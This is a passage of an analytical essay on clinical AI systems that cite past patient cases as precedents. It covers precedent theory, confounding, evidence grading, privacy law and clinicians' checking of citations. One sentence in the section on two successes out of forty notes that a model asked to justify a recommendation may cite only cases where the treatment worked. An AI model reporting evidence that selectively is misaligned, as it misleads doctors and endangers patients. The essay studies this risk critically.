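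A counterexample would be a patient with the same treatment history who also had heart failure, and for whom the board chose another drug. Such a patient would make Case 1147 much less persuasive, and a system could search for one before making a recommendation.

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty explains more exactly when a precedent constrains a later decision. He treats a decision as ranking the court's reason for it above the reasons on the other side, and says later courts must not contradict that ranking.

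Suppose that Case 1147's board chose carfilzomib because the patient's myeloma no longer responded to lenalidomide or daratumumab. The only reason against it was that the patient lived far from the hospital and would have to travel there often for infusions. The decision then establishes this ranking:

{two drugs no longer work} > {long journey}

Suppose that the current patient also lives far away. The comparison is now:

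{two drugs no longer work} against {long journey, heart failure}

Case 1147 doesn't settle whether to use carfilzomib here, because its board never weighed heart failure against the need for a new drug. A doctor can choose another treatment without contradicting the board's decision, and could also choose carfilzomib but would need to justify the risk to the heart on other grounds.

What the doctor can conclude therefore depends on what Case 1147's record says about the heart:

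| Case 1147's record | What it means for the current patient |
| --- | --- |
| Heart failure of similar severity, which the board considered | The precedent covers this risk and supports carfilzomib |
| A healthy heart | The doctor can distinguish the precedent |
| Nothing about the heart | The precedent gives no guidance on this risk |

If the doctor chooses another drug because of the heart failure, that decision creates a new ranking, which can guide treatment for the next patient with the same problem. But this works only if someone records the reason. Otherwise, the case memory will contain two patients with almost identical treatment histories and different drugs, and nothing to explain the difference.

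Ethicists also reason from cases. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defend casuistry, a tradition that starts from particular cases instead of general principles. Both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about cases even when they disagreed about principles.

Jonsen and Toulmin begin with paradigm cases, in which the right answer is clear, and move step by step to harder ones. They presume that the same answer holds in similar cases, though unusual circumstances can overturn that presumption. They compare this to clinical diagnosis, in which doctors learn the typical form of a disease and then judge how far a patient's case differs from it.

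A system that retrieves the nearest patient won't necessarily find a paradigm case. Case 1147 may have been a difficult decision that divided the board. The doctor might learn more from two clear cases, one of a patient with a healthy heart who was an obvious candidate for carfilzomib, and one of a patient whose heart failure was severe enough to rule the drug out. The doctor could then judge which of them the current patient resembles more.

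### Where the comparison with law breaks down

In countries such as England and the United States, a lower court generally has to follow relevant precedents from the courts above it, and the losing side can appeal if it doesn't. A doctor has no such duty to follow Case 1147. The case is more like a decision from a foreign court, which a judge may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow.

A hospital could give its tumor board's decisions more authority, for example by requiring doctors to explain in writing why they departed from the decision in a closely similar case. This would encourage consistency and make doctors look for real differences between patients. It would also make a bad habit harder to change, and medicine has no direct equivalent of a higher court that can overrule an earlier decision. Myeloma treatment changes quickly, so a choice that was reasonable in 2024 could be outdated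 two years later.

Courts also publish reasons, at least for the decisions that lawyers usually cite. Horty's approach depends on them, because the stated reason determines how far a precedent extends. When no reason is stated, one can still use a more cautious approach, which he calls the result model. Under this model, the earlier decision controls only cases in which the argument for the same result is at least as strong. The doctor therefore need not follow Case 1147 if there is any new reason against carfilzomib, or if the current patient's case lacks even one of the facts that favored the drug in the earlier case.

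The reasons that a language model adds to HemaGuide's case memory can't fill this gap, because they don't establish which considerations the board ranked above others. The model writes them from the board's decision and the patient's record, without knowing how the board reached that decision. A doctor who relied on them might apply Case 1147 to patients whom the board would have treated differently.

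A courtroom also has an opposing lawyer, whose job includes finding differences the other side would prefer to ignore. A doctor reading a recommendation usually has no one in that role. HYPO generates arguments for both sides, and a clinical system could do something similar by listing every recorded difference that bears on the recommended drug and anything important missing from the earlier record. For Case 1147, the list would include "Current patient has heart failure; earlier patient's heart function not recorded."

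Tumor boards could make it easier to judge whether a cited patient is similar by recording the main reasons against each treatment they choose, as well as the reasons for it. If Case 1147's board had written "carfilzomib acceptable because heart function is normal", the next doctor would know at once that the decision didn't apply to a patient with heart failure.

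## Whether a past case is evidence for the treatment

Suppose the patient in Case 1147 turns out to have had heart failure as severe as the current patient's, so the two are alike in everything that matters. Even then, the record may show that a tumor board chose carfilzomib and that the patient did well after taking it, but it can rarely establish that the patient did well because of the drug, since nobody knows how the same patient would have done on a different one.

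Many case memories can show only which treatments doctors chose. Liu and colleagues' TreatRAG gives the language model past patients' diagnoses and prescriptions, but not whether the patients got better. Zoller and colleagues say HemaGuide's case memory includes follow-up data, but its cases are recent. A patient treated in December 2025 could have had only about six months of follow-up when the article appeared in June 2026.

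A decision without an outcome still has some value. Case 1147's board knew the patient, and its choice suggests that carfilzomib was at least a reasonable option. But this is expert opinion. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, expert opinion is an interpretation of evidence rather than a category of it, so anyone relying on an expert's opinion should describe the evidence behind it. For Case 1147, that evidence might be a clinical trial, which the doctor could read directly.

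### Two successes out of forty

Now suppose the case memory does include outcomes and the hospital has treated 40 patients similar to the current one. Twelve received regimen A, based on carfilzomib, and 28 received regimen B, based on another drug.

| Regimen | Patients | Responded | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| B | 28 | 17 | 61% |

The system recommends A and cites two patients who responded to it, one of them Case 1147. Both citations are true, but a doctor who sees only these two cases could easily conclude that A usually works. In fact, A failed in two-thirds of the patients who received it, and B had almost twice the response rate.

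If the system had picked two of the 12 patients at random, the chance of getting two responders would have been 1 in 11 (4/12 × 3/11). This selection can happen unintentionally. A model told to justify its recommendation may pick cases in which the treatment worked, or a developer may have removed unsuccessful cases from the store because they seemed like bad examples.

The system could print the counts for both regimens beside the cited cases. The doctor would then know that A had usually failed, but not necessarily that B was better. The response rates differ by about 27 percentage points, but with so few patients the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in A's favor to 52 points in B's.

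### Why doctors chose each regimen

The counts could mislead even with many more patients, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill each patient is. A treatment that they reserve for the sickest patients can look worse than it is. This distortion is called confounding by indication.

Suppose the hospital's doctors tended to give A to patients whose myeloma was growing quickly. The same 40 patients might then divide like this:

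| Myeloma | Responded to A | Responded to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing | 2 of 3 (67%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Fast-growing | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All patients | 4 of 12 (33%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |

The two regimens did about equally well within each type of myeloma. B looked much better overall because most patients who received it had slow-growing disease, which responded more often to either regimen.

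A statistician can adjust for this by estimating what would have happened if both regimens had gone to the same mix of patients. Of the 40 patients, 27 had slow-growing disease and 13 had fast-growing disease, so the adjusted response rates are:

A: (27 × 2/3 + 13 × 2/9) / 40 ≈ 52%

B: (27 × 16/24 + 13 × 1/4) / 40 ≈ 53%

The difference has shrunk from 27 points to about one. This works only because someone recorded how fast each patient's myeloma was growing. The Stanford consultation service that Gombar and colleagues describe can adjust for many characteristics at once with propensity scores. A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, given everything recorded about them. The analysts compare patients who have similar scores but received different treatments. If doctors chose A for patients who seemed strong enough to travel for frequent infusions,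 and nobody wrote this down, the scores would not account for it. In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives which treatment, so both recorded and unrecorded differences tend to balance out.

Doctors' choices can also hide a drug's risks. If they avoided giving carfilzomib to patients with weak hearts, whom it was most likely to harm, the hospital's records would contain few examples of the drug making heart failure worse. Someone who searched those records might wrongly conclude that carfilzomib was safe for the heart. For the current patient, this mistake could be more serious than misjudging the response rate.

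### Missing, outdated and repeated cases

Outcomes can be missing for reasons connected to the outcome. Suppose five of the eight patients who didn't respond to A moved to a hospice or another hospital before anyone recorded the result. The case memory would then show four responders among seven patients with known outcomes, so A's response rate would appear to be 57 percent instead of 33. GRADE lists incomplete or short follow-up among the limitations that can weaken an observational study. A system could at least report how many of the similar patients have no recorded outcome.

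Waiting for outcomes creates a different problem, because treatments change in the meantime. The Parkinson's disease records behind *PACE-RAG* run from 2010 to 2023, and the search uses each patient's latest note, so a patient who stopped attending in 2012 could still be used as a precedent. HemaGuide's newer cases are more likely to reflect current practice, but there has been less time to find out how those patients fared. If each citation showed the date of the decision and the length of follow-up, the doctor could judge both problems.

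Systems that search published case reports are also subject to publication bias, which occurs when published results differ from unpublished ones. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, this bias is more common with observational data. A doctor has more reason to write a report when a patient recovers after an unusual treatment than when the patient gets no better. A hospital's case memory has an advantage because it can include ordinary failures that nobody would have published.

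But when doctors follow advice based on the hospital's past choices, their decisions can become new precedents for the same advice. In the invented example, 70 percent of the patients received B. Suppose the system recommends B for the next 60 patients because it is the usual choice, and doctors follow the advice for 54 of them. B's share rises to 82 of 100 patients, and the precedent looks stronger, even if nobody has checked whether any of the new patients responded. To limit this, the hospital could mark decisions that doctors made with the system's help and exclude them when counting how often doctors chose each treatment.

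### Correcting for the most common prescription

*PACE-RAG* uses the term "majority bias" for a model's tendency to copy the drugs that most of the retrieved patients took, whether or not the current patient needs them. The paper found that retrieving more patients can make this worse. With TreatRAG's search, the current patient's doctor had also prescribed 49 percent of the drugs in the closest patient's record. Across the seven closest patients, the share fell to 33 percent, because the extra records brought in drugs for unrelated problems.

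PACE-RAG begins with a draft prescription, which a language model writes from the current note and up to three earlier visits. It then works through four steps:

1. Find the symptoms that matter. The model copies up to two specific phrases from the current note, such as "weakness in hands", and searches for past patients who match each one.
2. List the drugs given for those symptoms. The model ignores routine drugs and lists nothing if the past notes don't explicitly connect a drug to the symptom.
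3. Revise the draft. The default is to keep the patient's current drugs. The model may add one if similar patients' cases strongly support it, and may remove one if the current patient's own notes document a problem such as a side effect.
4. Explain the prescription to the doctor.

The researchers tested the system on records from 947 people with Parkinson's at a Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of American hospital records. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for agreement with what doctors prescribed. All the methods except the last used the same small language model, Qwen3-8B.

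| Method | Parkinson's | MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 75.6 | 34.2 |
| Model with guidelines | 69.7 | 27.5 |
| TreatRAG | 74.9 | 41.1 |
| PACE-RAG | 80.8 | 47.2 |
| Copying the last visit's drugs | 80.1 | 40.6 |

PACE-RAG clearly improved on TreatRAG, but for Parkinson's it scored less than a point higher than a method that just repeated the previous prescription. The scores were close because PACE-RAG kept almost every drug that the Parkinson's doctors kept, but identified only 1.4 percent of the drugs they stopped and 0.9 percent of the new drugs they started. TreatRAG identified 15.8 percent of the new drugs. For Parkinson's patients with no recent medication history, PACE-RAG's score fell to 2.7, compared with 35.6 for TreatRAG.

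So PACE-RAG avoids copying the majority largely by repeating the patient's own last prescription, which is a sensible default when the patient's condition is stable. But a doctor is most likely to want a precedent when considering a change of treatment, and the system almost never predicted the right change for Parkinson's. On MIMIC-IV, it had a larger advantage over copying the last prescription, but it identified only 1.5 percent of the new drugs.

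Three Parkinson's specialists also compared the recommendations and the reasoning behind them without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred PACE-RAG in 43 percent of comparisons and TreatRAG in 31 percent, and rated the rest as ties. This is modest evidence that PACE-RAG's reasons were more convincing, but like the F1 scores, it can't show whether patients would have done better.

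Matching doctors' prescriptions is a doubtful goal anyway. By the study's measure, about 24 percent of the drug pairs in the Parkinson's patients' real prescriptions could interact harmfully. Doctors may have had good reasons to accept many of these risks, but a system that matched their prescriptions perfectly would also reproduce any risks they accepted without good reason.

The researchers also tried giving guidelines to PACE-RAG along with past cases, and its score fell slightly, from 81.0 to 80.1. They suggest that the long guideline texts distracted the model. The score could also have fallen because the guidelines were right and the hospital's doctors had departed from them.

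### Showing patients with different outcomes

Another way to counter selective citation is to retrieve patients whose outcomes differed. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes KAMELEON, a system that does this to predict whether intensive care patients will die in the hospital or be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. KAMELEON finds the 50 most similar past patients and separates those who had the outcome from those who didn't. It then gives a language model the closest one or two from each group, including their doctors' notes. The model writes a prediction with its reasons, and a conventional machine learning program combines these with laboratory results, vital signs and other data.

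The best versions of the complete system had an AUROC of 0.85 for readmission and 0.92 for death. The language model's own predictions scored only 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. Its written reasons still helped, since removing them from the complete system lowered the AUROC for readmission to 0.70. But Datta and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the contrasting patients, so it is unclear whether showing both outcomes helped.

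One of the model's sample explanations cites a single similar patient who was readmitted and calls this "a trend". Retrieving patients with each outcome evidently doesn't stop a model from generalizing from one patient.

Showing equal numbers from each group can also distort how common an outcome is. Only about 4 percent of the patients in the readmission data were readmitted. If two of the 50 most similar patients were readmitted, showing one who was and one who wasn't could make a 4 percent risk look like an even chance. For each regimen, a treatment recommender could show one patient who responded and one who didn't, but it would still need to say how many patients were in each group.

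### When one case is worth citing

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Case reports usually drop to very low because they describe only people who received the treatment, without an explicit comparison to other patients. Case 1147 would also rate very low, even if its record included a good outcome.

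Evidence from studies of many patients can also be rated very low. GRADE's handbook gives the example of eight observational studies that compared early and late treatment of influenza with oseltamivir. None had adjusted for differences such as age, chronic lung disease or vaccination, so the reviewers lowered the rating from low to very low.

Evidence of harm is a partial exception. MAGICapp's *How to rate Risk of bias in Observational studies* gives the example of bowel perforation from colonoscopy. Perforation almost never happens to people who don't have the procedure, so a large series of representative patients can provide high-quality evidence of the risk without a comparison group. MAGICapp cautions against confusing such a series with isolated case reports.

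Even a single case can justify a precaution. Suppose the search finds a patient with heart failure who needed intensive care after a second dose of carfilzomib. The doctor can't tell from the record whether the drug was responsible, but still has good reason to order a heart scan before prescribing it. If the warning is mistaken, the new patient has an unnecessary scan, whereas mistaken reassurance could be fatal. A case that suggests safety should therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that suggests danger.

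A single case can also show that a treatment is feasible. If a past patient with heart failure completed six months of carfilzomib at a reduced dose, with regular heart scans, the doctor knows that at least one such patient could tolerate it and can adapt that patient's treatment plan. The case doesn't show how many others tried the same plan and had to stop.

For rare diseases, there may be little evidence besides past cases. In the hospital data that Liu and colleagues used, 9,699 of the 25,809 diagnoses appeared in fewer than 50 patients each, and about 14 percent of all patients had at least one of these diagnoses. For these patients, retrieving similar cases raised the F1 score of the language model BioGPT from 0.10 to 0.33 but left another model, Flan-T5, at 0.23. These scores also measure agreement with past prescriptions.

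When a patient has a rare disease, a matching past case may be most useful for finding the doctor who treated it. Epic, an American maker of electronic health record software, offers a tool called Look-Alikes, which the University of Ottawa says connects doctors who face a rare or puzzling case with others who have seen similar patients. A doctor who treated a similar patient may remember why they rejected another drug, or what happened after the last note in the record.

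Trials can also leave gaps in common diseases. *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions* discusses treatment "clashes", in which a patient has both a reason to receive a drug and a reason to avoid it. One example is breast cancer in someone with high blood pressure, since some cancer drugs raise blood pressure further. About 26 in 10,000 women have both conditions. A patient with myeloma and heart failure who might need carfilzomib faces the same kind of clash. Without a relevant trial, the doctor has less reason to ignore Case 1147, though the case is no stronger as evidence.

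### Comparing whole groups

The doctors who treated the girl with lupus at Stanford faced such a gap. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, report that they found no studies of anticlotting drugs for a child in her situation. Frankovich searched the records of all 98 children rather than looking for the most similar past patient. She looked for words such as "thrombosis" and "pancreatitis", read the surrounding sentences, and counted how many children with each risk factor had developed a clot.

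| Risk factor | Children with a clot | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy protein in the urine for over 60 days | 7 of 23 | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

Relative risk is the risk among children with the factor divided by the risk among those without it. The intervals are very wide, but the first two are entirely above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain those two results. The antibodies had been one of the doctors' reasons for worrying about a clot, but they made no apparent difference in this group.

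Three of the eight children with pancreatitis had no recorded clot. A system that cited one of those three as the closest match could have reassured the doctors even though the group as a whole gave them good reason to worry.

The doctors could use the search to estimate the risk of a clot but not the effect of treatment. The published figures compare children with and without each risk factor, not children who did and didn't receive anticlotting drugs. They also don't include bleeding, which Digitale (2011) explains was a serious concern because the girl needed invasive procedures such as a kidney biopsy. The doctors had to combine the clot figures with what they already knew about the drugs. Even after the girl recovered, Frankovich and colleagues wrote that "we may never really know" whether the decision was correct.

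Three years later, Longhurst and two other researchers proposed making such searches routine. *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014) describes a function in the electronic record that would help doctors use data from groups of patients when good trial evidence was missing. The researchers also wanted it to help identify which questions most needed randomized trials. Regimens A and B would be good candidates for a trial, since doctors at the hospital used both and the adjusted response rates were almost equal. If doctors randomly assigned willing patients to A or B, the hospital's records could eventually show whether one worked better.

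Stanford tested the idea with a team of experts instead of a button, because Gombar and colleagues thought doctors needed help with incomplete records and difficult statistics. They estimated the cost at about $550 per consultation. According to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, the team had fulfilled 83 of 100 requests when the study ended in 2019. Ten of these directly informed a patient's care, and 52 guided further research. HemaGuide typically produces a recommendation in 39 seconds, but it doesn't make this kind of adjusted comparison between treatments.

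Epic now offers something closer to the original button. Its Best Care Choices tool shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering, using Cosmos, a database covering about 300 million patients. Having so many records makes chance much less of a problem, but it doesn't remove confounding by indication. If the invented hospital had treated 40,000 patients instead of 40, and its doctors had chosen regimens in the same way, the unadjusted response rates would still be 33 and 61 percent, and the misleading difference between them would look far more certain.

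## Whether clinicians can open the cited patient's record

A doctor has to read a past case to judge how strong it is as evidence. Unlike a published paper, Case 1147 is another patient's medical record, which the hospital has to keep confidential, so the doctor may see only part of it.

### From a case number to the full chart

A system could give the doctor one of four things:

| What the doctor sees | What the doctor can check | What stays hidden |
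| --- | --- | --- |
| Case number | At most, that a record with this number exists | Everything about the patient |
| Summary | Whether the stated facts fit the current patient | Errors and omissions in the summary |
| Redacted note | The summary against the doctors' own words | Whatever the hospital removed |
| Full record | Scans, lab results and later events | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

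The case number doesn't show whether the earlier patient had heart failure. A summary helps only if its writer thought the heart was worth mentioning. A redacted note might include "heart function normal", and the full record would also contain the scan on which that finding was based and any later heart trouble.

HemaGuide records where each case's tumor board document is, but Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not connected to the hospital's electronic health records. A doctor who wanted to see the heart scan would have to find out whose record "1147" is and then look up the scan separately.

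### Recognizing a patient without a name

Hospitals have two main ways to conceal a patient's identity. The European Data Protection Board's page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains that pseudonymization makes data harder, but not impossible, to link to a person. A typical example is replacing a name with "1147" and keeping a separate list of names and numbers. Anonymization makes it impossible to link the data to anyone, so EU data protection law no longer applies.

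Zoller and colleagues call HemaGuide's case numbers "fully anonymous", but the case memory stores each number with the path to its source file. The record is therefore pseudonymized at most for anyone at the hospital who can open that file. The team also describes its general handling of patient information as pseudonymized.

Removing the patient's name may not make a record anonymous, because a long medical history can identify someone. Suppose a hospital's case memory covers 1,000 myeloma patients, of whom 200 have relapsed twice. If 30 percent of those 200 have taken both lenalidomide and daratumumab, and 10 percent of that group also have heart failure, six patients remain. They probably differ in age, so a colleague or neighbor who knows these facts and the patient's age could pick out the right record and read everything else in it.

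Most of these facts would also make the record a good match for the current patient, so the more closely a precedent fits, the easier its patient may be to recognize. If the hospital has seen only ten people with a disease, the diagnosis and an age might be enough to identify one of them, yet doctors have the least other evidence for rare diseases.

The risk can also grow after the hospital has released a record. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, recommends reassessing anonymized data periodically because AI and other techniques for identifying people keep improving.

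### What HemaGuide's developers changed

Zoller and colleagues kept the real case memory on hospital premises and ran the language model there too. They also wanted to compare HemaGuide with outside models, so they built a new, fictitious case from each real one they used for benchmarking. They made these changes:

- They altered all information about the timing of the diagnosis, the treatment and the course of the disease.
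- They replaced every genetic finding with an invented combination that made clinical sense.
- They replaced rare additional diagnoses and unusual drug combinations with comparable ones, or described them more generally.
- They removed details such as occupation, origin and family circumstances.
- They changed ages slightly, but never across a threshold that affects treatment, such as eligibility for a transplant.

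The researchers wanted to know whether a model would reach a suitable decision, and a fictitious patient with the same clinical problem was a sensible way to test that.

The same changes would make Case 1147 a poor precedent. A doctor couldn't tell from altered dates how soon the myeloma had returned after each drug, or from invented genetic findings whether the earlier patient's disease was as aggressive as the current patient's. And if the earlier patient's heart failure came from amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in organs, the altered record might mention only "heart disease", omitting the detail most likely to distinguish the two patients.

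Someone preparing such a record can try to preserve whatever matters to the decision, as Zoller and colleagues did with age. But they have to predict what will matter, and a detail that made no difference to the first patient's treatment may be decisive for a later patient's.

Visibly omitting a detail would be safer than replacing it with an invented one. A doctor who reads "additional diagnosis withheld" knows to ask about it, but would have no reason to question a plausible invented diagnosis.

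### Using one patient's record to treat another in the United States

American law is fairly permissive. In answer to a very similar question, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, lets a doctor share one patient's information with a provider treating someone else, without the first patient's written authorization. HHS gives the example of telling a surgical patient's doctor about a relative's bad reaction to anesthetics. Psychotherapy notes are an exception and require authorization.

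HIPAA permits this sharing but doesn't require it, so a hospital could refuse to open Case 1147. Patients can also ask a hospital to restrict the use of their information. The hospital doesn't have to agree, but if it does, it must comply except in emergency treatment. A hospital with a case memory would therefore need to keep restricted records out of the search results.

Under the rule's official preamble, quoted in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the law firm Bricker, consultations between providers also count as treatment. That would cover a doctor who phones the hospital that treated the patient in Case 1147. It is less clear whether the HHS answer covers a program that searches thousands of records to find a suitable patient, since the anesthetics example involves a known relative and a specific medical question.

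### The rules in Germany and the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but leaves many details of medical data use to national law, so it does not directly settle whether clinicians can open the cited patient's record.

In Germany, Zoller and colleagues relied on section 6 of the Health Data Use Act, the Bundestag's *Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz* (2024). This section allows a hospital to reuse its own treatment records without consent for quality assurance and patient safety, research, or statistics. The hospital must pseudonymize the records, anonymize them as soon as the purpose allows, limit access to authorized staff, and log each use.

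Treating another patient isn't on the list. The HemaGuide team processed its data only for research. A hospital that wanted to use such a system in routine care could argue that doing so promotes patient safety. Otherwise, it would need a different legal basis, such as the earlier patients' consent.

German patients have limited control over this reuse. Koordinierungsgruppe GFDI, a group of research organizations, praises the current law in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen* (2026) for giving patients no opt-out, because this avoids bias in the data. Patients who opt out may differ from those who don't, so a case memory without them could give a distorted picture. The draft law the group was commenting on would renumber section 6 but would not change a hospital's right to use its own records for research.

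A doctor at another hospital may also be unable to open the record, because under section 6 a hospital generally can't share identifiable records with outsiders unless the patient consents or another law allows it. The hospital may share anonymized records, but anonymizing them can remove detail.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has made the meaning of "identifiable" more flexible in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body responsible for failing banks, was considering compensation for former shareholders and creditors, and had passed pseudonymized data to a third party. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform the people concerned.

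According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the EU Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymized data are personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines these terms identically.

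The European Data Protection Board followed this approach in draft guidelines in July 2026. The same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Case 1147 could therefore be personal data for the hospital that treated the patient but anonymous for a doctor elsewhere who has only a summary and no realistic way to identify the patient.

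The ruling makes it easier to share summaries but doesn't help much with checking them. If the hospital gives the outside doctor a link to the original record, the doctor can identify the patient, and the data become personal again. A detailed treatment history might also make the patient identifiable, even without a link. Nor does the ruling clearly exempt a German hospital from the ban on passing records to outsiders, because the hospital itself can still identify the patient.

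The law may change again. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. A compromise among the member states would have stated that pseudonymized data aren't personal for an organization that can't identify the individual, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. But in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin.

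### When the cited record changes or disappears

Even a doctor with full access may see a different version of the record from the one the system used. Suppose the system recommends carfilzomib in March and reports that the patient in Case 1147 stopped lenalidomide because it no longer worked. In April, someone corrects the record to say that the patient stopped because of a rash. An investigator who opens it in June will conclude that the system misreported the case, although it reported the March version accurately.

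A correction can also make a doctor look careless. If the hospital adds the earlier patient's heart failure to the record in April, anyone who reads it later may think the doctor ignored an obvious warning in March.

Once a hospital deletes the cited data, the citation no longer leads to a record. The German act requires hospitals to delete the data they reuse within 30 years of starting to reuse them. Anonymization could cut the citation's link to the patient much sooner, because the hospital must anonymize the records once its purpose no longer requires that link. Where a hospital relies on consent, a patient may also withdraw it.

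To remove every trace of a case, the hospital would have to take it out of the search and also find and delete its embeddings, any saved prompts, and any copies in other patients' charts. If the system pasted a summary of Case 1147 into the current patient's chart, that patient might read it after requesting their own records.

HemaGuide keeps its guidelines under version control and alerts users when a newer version is available online. Zoller and colleagues describe no equivalent for the case memory. A hospital could give each case a version number and save the exact text the model received. The citation would then read "Case 1147, version 3, March 2026", and an investigator could compare that version with the current one.

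These snapshots would also help after a correction. If the hospital kept a list of the recommendations that cited version 3, it could tell the doctors who received them that the lenalidomide entry was wrong. Some of their patients might still be taking a drug prescribed partly because of that error.

But a snapshot preserves information that the hospital may have a duty to delete. As a compromise, the hospital could keep snapshots for a fixed period, store them separately from the searchable case memory, and open them only to investigate a particular recommendation. After deleting a snapshot, it could leave a note with the case number and the date of deletion. Readers couldn't use the note to check whether the citation had been accurate, but they would know that the hospital had deleted the record and wouldn't suspect the model of inventing it.

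### Checking a case without opening all of it

A system could show every doctor a summary and let those with a good reason request more. This would suit tumor boards better than emergency departments. HemaGuide can produce a recommendation the day before a board meets, which would leave some time for a colleague to approve a request. A triage nurse with a full waiting room couldn't wait that long.

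Often, the doctor needs only one fact from the record. They could ask the hospital, "Did this patient have heart failure when the board chose carfilzomib, and how severe was it?" Someone with access to the chart could reply, "No, the scan was normal." That would settle whether the precedent covers the current patient and reveal very little else. The hospital would have to watch for repeated questions about the same case, since individually harmless answers can together identify the patient.

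An independent reviewer could answer such questions and also check citations that nobody has questioned. The reviewer shouldn't have helped build the system and shouldn't be treating the current patient. Under the German rules, it would be simplest for the reviewer to work for the hospital that holds the records. Work between hospitals could follow the Munich test of HemaGuide, in which the team ran the system at the Munich hospital on that hospital's own de-identified cases.

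Reviewing every citation could take a long time. If HemaGuide had cited three past patients for each of the 64 people in its one-month trial, a reviewer would have had 192 citations to check, which would take 32 hours at ten minutes each. Checking a random sample of 20 would take a little over three hours, but even if the reviewer found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

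Checking a sample also doesn't show whether Case 1147 is right for the patient a doctor is treating today. To find that out, the doctor has to know which detail to ask about, and the reviewer has to look it up. A doctor who doesn't think of the heart won't ask about it, and a reviewer who checks only whether the summary matches the record may not mention it.

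## Whether citations improve clinicians' checking and decisions

Access to Case 1147 helps the current patient only if a doctor reads the record and makes a better decision as a result. This requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a citation made doctors more willing to accept any advice, they would accept more good advice but also more bad advice.

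A citation could increase clinicians' trust in advice more than their checking of it, because people have less reason to check something they already trust. Developers sometimes treat checking and trust as a single benefit. For example, in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant at a Brussels hospital that keeps its sources in a collapsed panel, which they say aids verification and reinforces trust.

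### How often people open the sources

OpenEvidence, which cites papers and guidelines rather than patients, has the largest known group of users. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the tool's monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that they often asked about treatments outside their own specialty. Most doctors NBC News asked said they click on the sources only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. This finding comes from interviews rather than usage logs, and beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* reports that NBC spoke with a little over two dozen people, including administrators and students.

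Checking only the surprising answers saves time, but it depends on the doctor knowing enough to be surprised. A myeloma specialist who saw carfilzomib recommended for someone with heart failure would probably open Case 1147. A general doctor covering for the specialist might not know about the risk and would then have no reason to look. A doctor who already favored carfilzomib wouldn't be surprised either. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reports that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinical decisions rather than altering them.

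Some doctors may check advice against their own knowledge instead of the cited cases, as the title of an interview study, *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (2026), suggests. This could catch a wrong dose of a familiar drug, but it can't confirm details about a past patient the doctor doesn't know, such as whether that patient had a healthy heart.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded how often people checked a chatbot's citations. They had 303 members of the public ask the chatbot questions, and some participants received answers with one or five numbered citations. Moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address. Participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent), and fewer than half of those who received citations did it even once. Doctors making treatment decisions have more at stake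 and may check more often, but reading a patient's record takes much more work than viewing a web address.

Ahmed and colleagues estimate that it takes two to five minutes to find a paper from its author and year and confirm that it supports a claim. Checking three such references would take six to fifteen minutes. A direct link to Case 1147 would remove the search, but a myeloma patient's history can take longer to read than an abstract.

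Occasional checks can also falsely reassure doctors. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references among the thousands they examined, so a doctor who clicks on a few will find real papers and may conclude that the answers are sound, although an answer can cite real papers and still be wrong.

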